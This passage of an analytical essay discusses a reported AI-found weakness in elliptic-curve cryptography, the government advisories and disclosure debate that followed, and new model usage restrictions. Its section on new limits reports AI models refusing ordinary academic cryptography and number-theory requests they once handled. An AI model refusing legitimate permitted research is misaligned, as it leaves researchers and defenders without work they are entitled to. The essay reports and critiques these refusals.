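Other messages were also hard to reconcile. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to upgrade quickly. The head of Britain's cybersecurity agency called for a "measured approach" for most users on the same day that the NSA told its own audience to speed up immediately. NIST posted a short statement late on December 3. According to Soghoian, NIST told organisations to accelerate aggressively and promised an earlier date for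 retiring the old codes, but named no algorithm and did not seem to address the private findings.

People with some expertise or good contacts began to fill the gap. Soghoian collected their hints:

- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had received a briefing and that the matter was serious. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected.
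- Rob Joyce, who used to work at the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves.
- Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that a common curve called P-256 was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people.

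The guidance that Valsorda studied came out with the NSA's warning. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA told operators of sensitive systems to find and remove several methods that the government does not approve for such systems. Some of these methods protect websites, software signatures and cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say these methods were broken. It also suggested larger versions of established codes, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot be upgraded yet.

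The government withheld the name but published guidance that pointed to it, which kept the secret mainly from the people who needed advice. Within two days, a specialist had worked out a likely answer from a public document. A foreign intelligence service employs many such specialists, but a hospital's IT manager usually has none and could not tell whether to deal with the patient records or the door locks first.

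### The market reaction

The December 2 warning led to what Reuters calls a dramatic decline in the price of bitcoin. Bitcoin owners use digital signatures to prove their right to spend coins, so a thief who could forge those signatures could take the coins. Investors did not know whether the weaknesses affected bitcoin, how much an attack would cost, or whether the currency's programmers had time to replace the signatures.

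A precise announcement might have caused a larger fall than the vague one, because Bitcoin's signatures use an elliptic curve and the secret weakness reportedly lies in elliptic-curve cryptography. The clearer objection to the secrecy is that it was unfair to investors, because anyone who had been briefed knew more than the people they were trading with.

More usefully, Google and Mozilla sped up their own moves to newer encryption. Many millions of people use their browsers, so a faster switch may protect more people than warnings to individual firms would.

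Soghoian worries about what less capable organisations will do under the same pressure. He compares the likely result to the repairs for the year-2000 bug, but without the years of planning and testing. A hurried replacement can itself take important systems offline. An organisation that knew which code was weak could replace it first and test the rest properly.

### The weakness in elliptic curves

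A New York Times report revealed the name on December 7, five days after the first warning. The report (Volz and Savage, 2026), reprinted in Portuguese as *NSA teme que IA coloque em risco um dos pilares da segurança*, describes alarm within the Trump administration over a common internet encryption standard. According to Slashdot's summary of the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), the weakness is in one version of the method, and attackers would not need a quantum computer to exploit it.

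Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a mathematical curve. A computer chooses a secret number, uses a special rule to add a known point to itself that many times, and publishes the resulting point. This takes a fraction of a second. Working backwards from the published point to the secret number is extremely hard. On a well-chosen 256-bit curve, the best publicly known method for an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

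This helps explain Schneier's caution about the word "broken". A method that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 268 million times faster, and cryptographers might well call the curve broken, but the attack would still be far beyond any criminal's means. A method that took 2⁶⁰ steps would be an emergency. Both would fit the published description of a mathematical weakness in a code that people use.

The reported details fit Valsorda's guess, since 256-bit curves are among the smaller ones in common use and larger curves would be harder to attack. But the public accounts don't establish exactly which curves are affected, and neither company named any in the joint statement. Organisations that rely on RSA still can't be sure it is safe.

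### Whether to slow the research

Anthropic and OpenAI defend their research by arguing that somebody has to look for weaknesses before attackers do. They test a model's code-breaking ability before release, and finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They add that laboratories outside the United States are also working on AI.

They borrow part of this argument from Shafi Goldwasser of MIT, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for her work on the theory of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, distinguishes caution in disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery. She supports cautious disclosure because, if a result threatens a code in use, experts need time to assess it and engineers need time to respond. She also welcomes closer cooperation between laboratories, security agencies and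 academics. She opposes slowing discovery because mathematics does not stay within national borders or inside a few companies, and because people came to trust modern codes through decades of open attempts to break them. Her distinction is sound, although she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

Her standard would justify the December secrecy but not the reported pause. Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's plan would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources complained that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. That comparison exaggerates the loss, since Anthropic could keep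 improving its models while it was not using them to attack codes. But two months is long enough to matter if a Chinese laboratory is examining the same mathematics.

Others want to go further than the NSA. Grubbs reports that on December 8 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed that governments and national laboratories might keep certain dangerous AI abilities, including code-breaking, to themselves.

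### New limits on what models will do

In December Anthropic also began barring its customers from this kind of research. Grubbs quotes the new rules, which appeared while he was writing his essay. They forbid using Claude to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems on which its security depends. The rules cover the post-quantum standards as well as the older codes, and they apply to every customer, including members of Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals.

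The limits help protect the withheld method, since customers could otherwise use a model to rediscover it. They also restrict more than secrecy requires. Anthropic acknowledges that they may block legitimate work, such as designing new codes or researching number theory, and may flag permitted work by mistake.

Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect less than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models. But the share of customers who do research in cryptography is probably also tiny, so the safeguards could stop most of their work and still affect very few sessions overall. The share of cryptographers' sessions that the safeguards block would be more informative.

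Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks that broad restrictions would be a disaster for public research. In the short term, he argues, they would hinder the repairs, because engineers could use AI models to understand an attack, find vulnerable systems, compare replacements and design new ones. He expects that large companies such as Google would later negotiate exceptions while start-ups and independent researchers went without. He also expects that some academics would move to Europe, others would join the AI laboratories, where their work would be secret, and talented students from abroad would stop coming to the United States. He fears that the NSA could gain, in the name of AI safety, the control over independent cryptography that it has sought at various times for half a century.

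Some of this is speculative. Cryptographers did excellent work before language models existed, and they can still use open-weight models. Grubbs wrote within days of the events, before anyone had measured how many legitimate requests the safeguards block. But his colleagues had already told him that models were refusing ordinary academic requests the models would have handled a few weeks earlier. His point about repairs is also hard to rebut, because the government wants the world to replace its codes quickly, and the people replacing them need to test the new ones.

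Anthropic could reduce the harm by giving selected cryptographers access to its model, as it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected software defenders. An independent committee could approve the researchers, as IBBIS does for biological data, so that neither Anthropic nor the NSA would choose who studies the codes they both depend on. Vetted researchers might still discover the secret weakness, but they could agree in advance to report it confidentially first.

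### Rediscovery in months, replacement in years

Attackers will probably find the weakness before defenders have finished replacing the affected codes. Two laboratories found it within a month or two of each other, if The New York Times' dates are right, and other companies' models are improving quickly. Replacing the codes will take years. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order from June 2026 requires US agencies to protect their most important systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of code, and gives them until 2035 to finish.

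It is uncertain how quickly others would find the weakness, partly because the published accounts differ. The joint statement says that the companies made their discoveries "separately", while Tangermann's summary says that OpenAI replicated Anthropic's result. If OpenAI already knew there was something to find, the short interval between the discoveries is weaker evidence of how soon someone would find it from scratch. But everyone has known roughly where to look since December 7.

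In the break-even calculation, fast rediscovery and slow repairs usually favour publication because publication speeds up repairs. Here it might not speed them up much, because defenders already have replacements and an engineer can install a post-quantum code without knowing how somebody attacked the old one. If replacement takes four years on average and rediscovery takes one, withholding the method leaves users exposed to attackers for about 3.2 years on average. Publishing it at once does less harm only if it cuts the average replacement time below that.

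Full publication might achieve that by convincing sceptics. Managers who have heard for years that quantum computers will eventually break their codes may find a working attack much more persuasive than another advisory. But the vague warnings already persuaded Google and Mozilla to move faster, so some of the benefit has come without publishing the method. The case for withholding it is fairly strong, as long as the warnings keep people working.

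The case for withholding the name of the affected code was much weaker. Knowing the name helps defenders decide what to replace first, and an attacker who knows only the name still has to find the method. Few organisations can replace everything at once, and the order matters more when the work takes years. This weakens the strongest argument for withholding the name, which is that organisations must replace both RSA and elliptic-curve codes anyway because quantum computers threaten both.

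A new code also does not protect messages that spies have already recorded, so each week between the discovery and the first warning left more of the most sensitive messages exposed. A short private delay to check the result was reasonable, but two months is a long time to let people keep sending secrets under a code that several companies and at least one government knew to be weaker than it seemed.

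Anthropic and OpenAI did not say when they would publish their methods or what event would lead them to do so. They could promise to publish once the main browsers, banks and messaging services have replaced the affected codes, or as soon as somebody else publishes the attack. If they wait until the last government system has replaced them too, the method would have to stay secret until 2035, which is unlikely because two laboratories found it in the same autumn.
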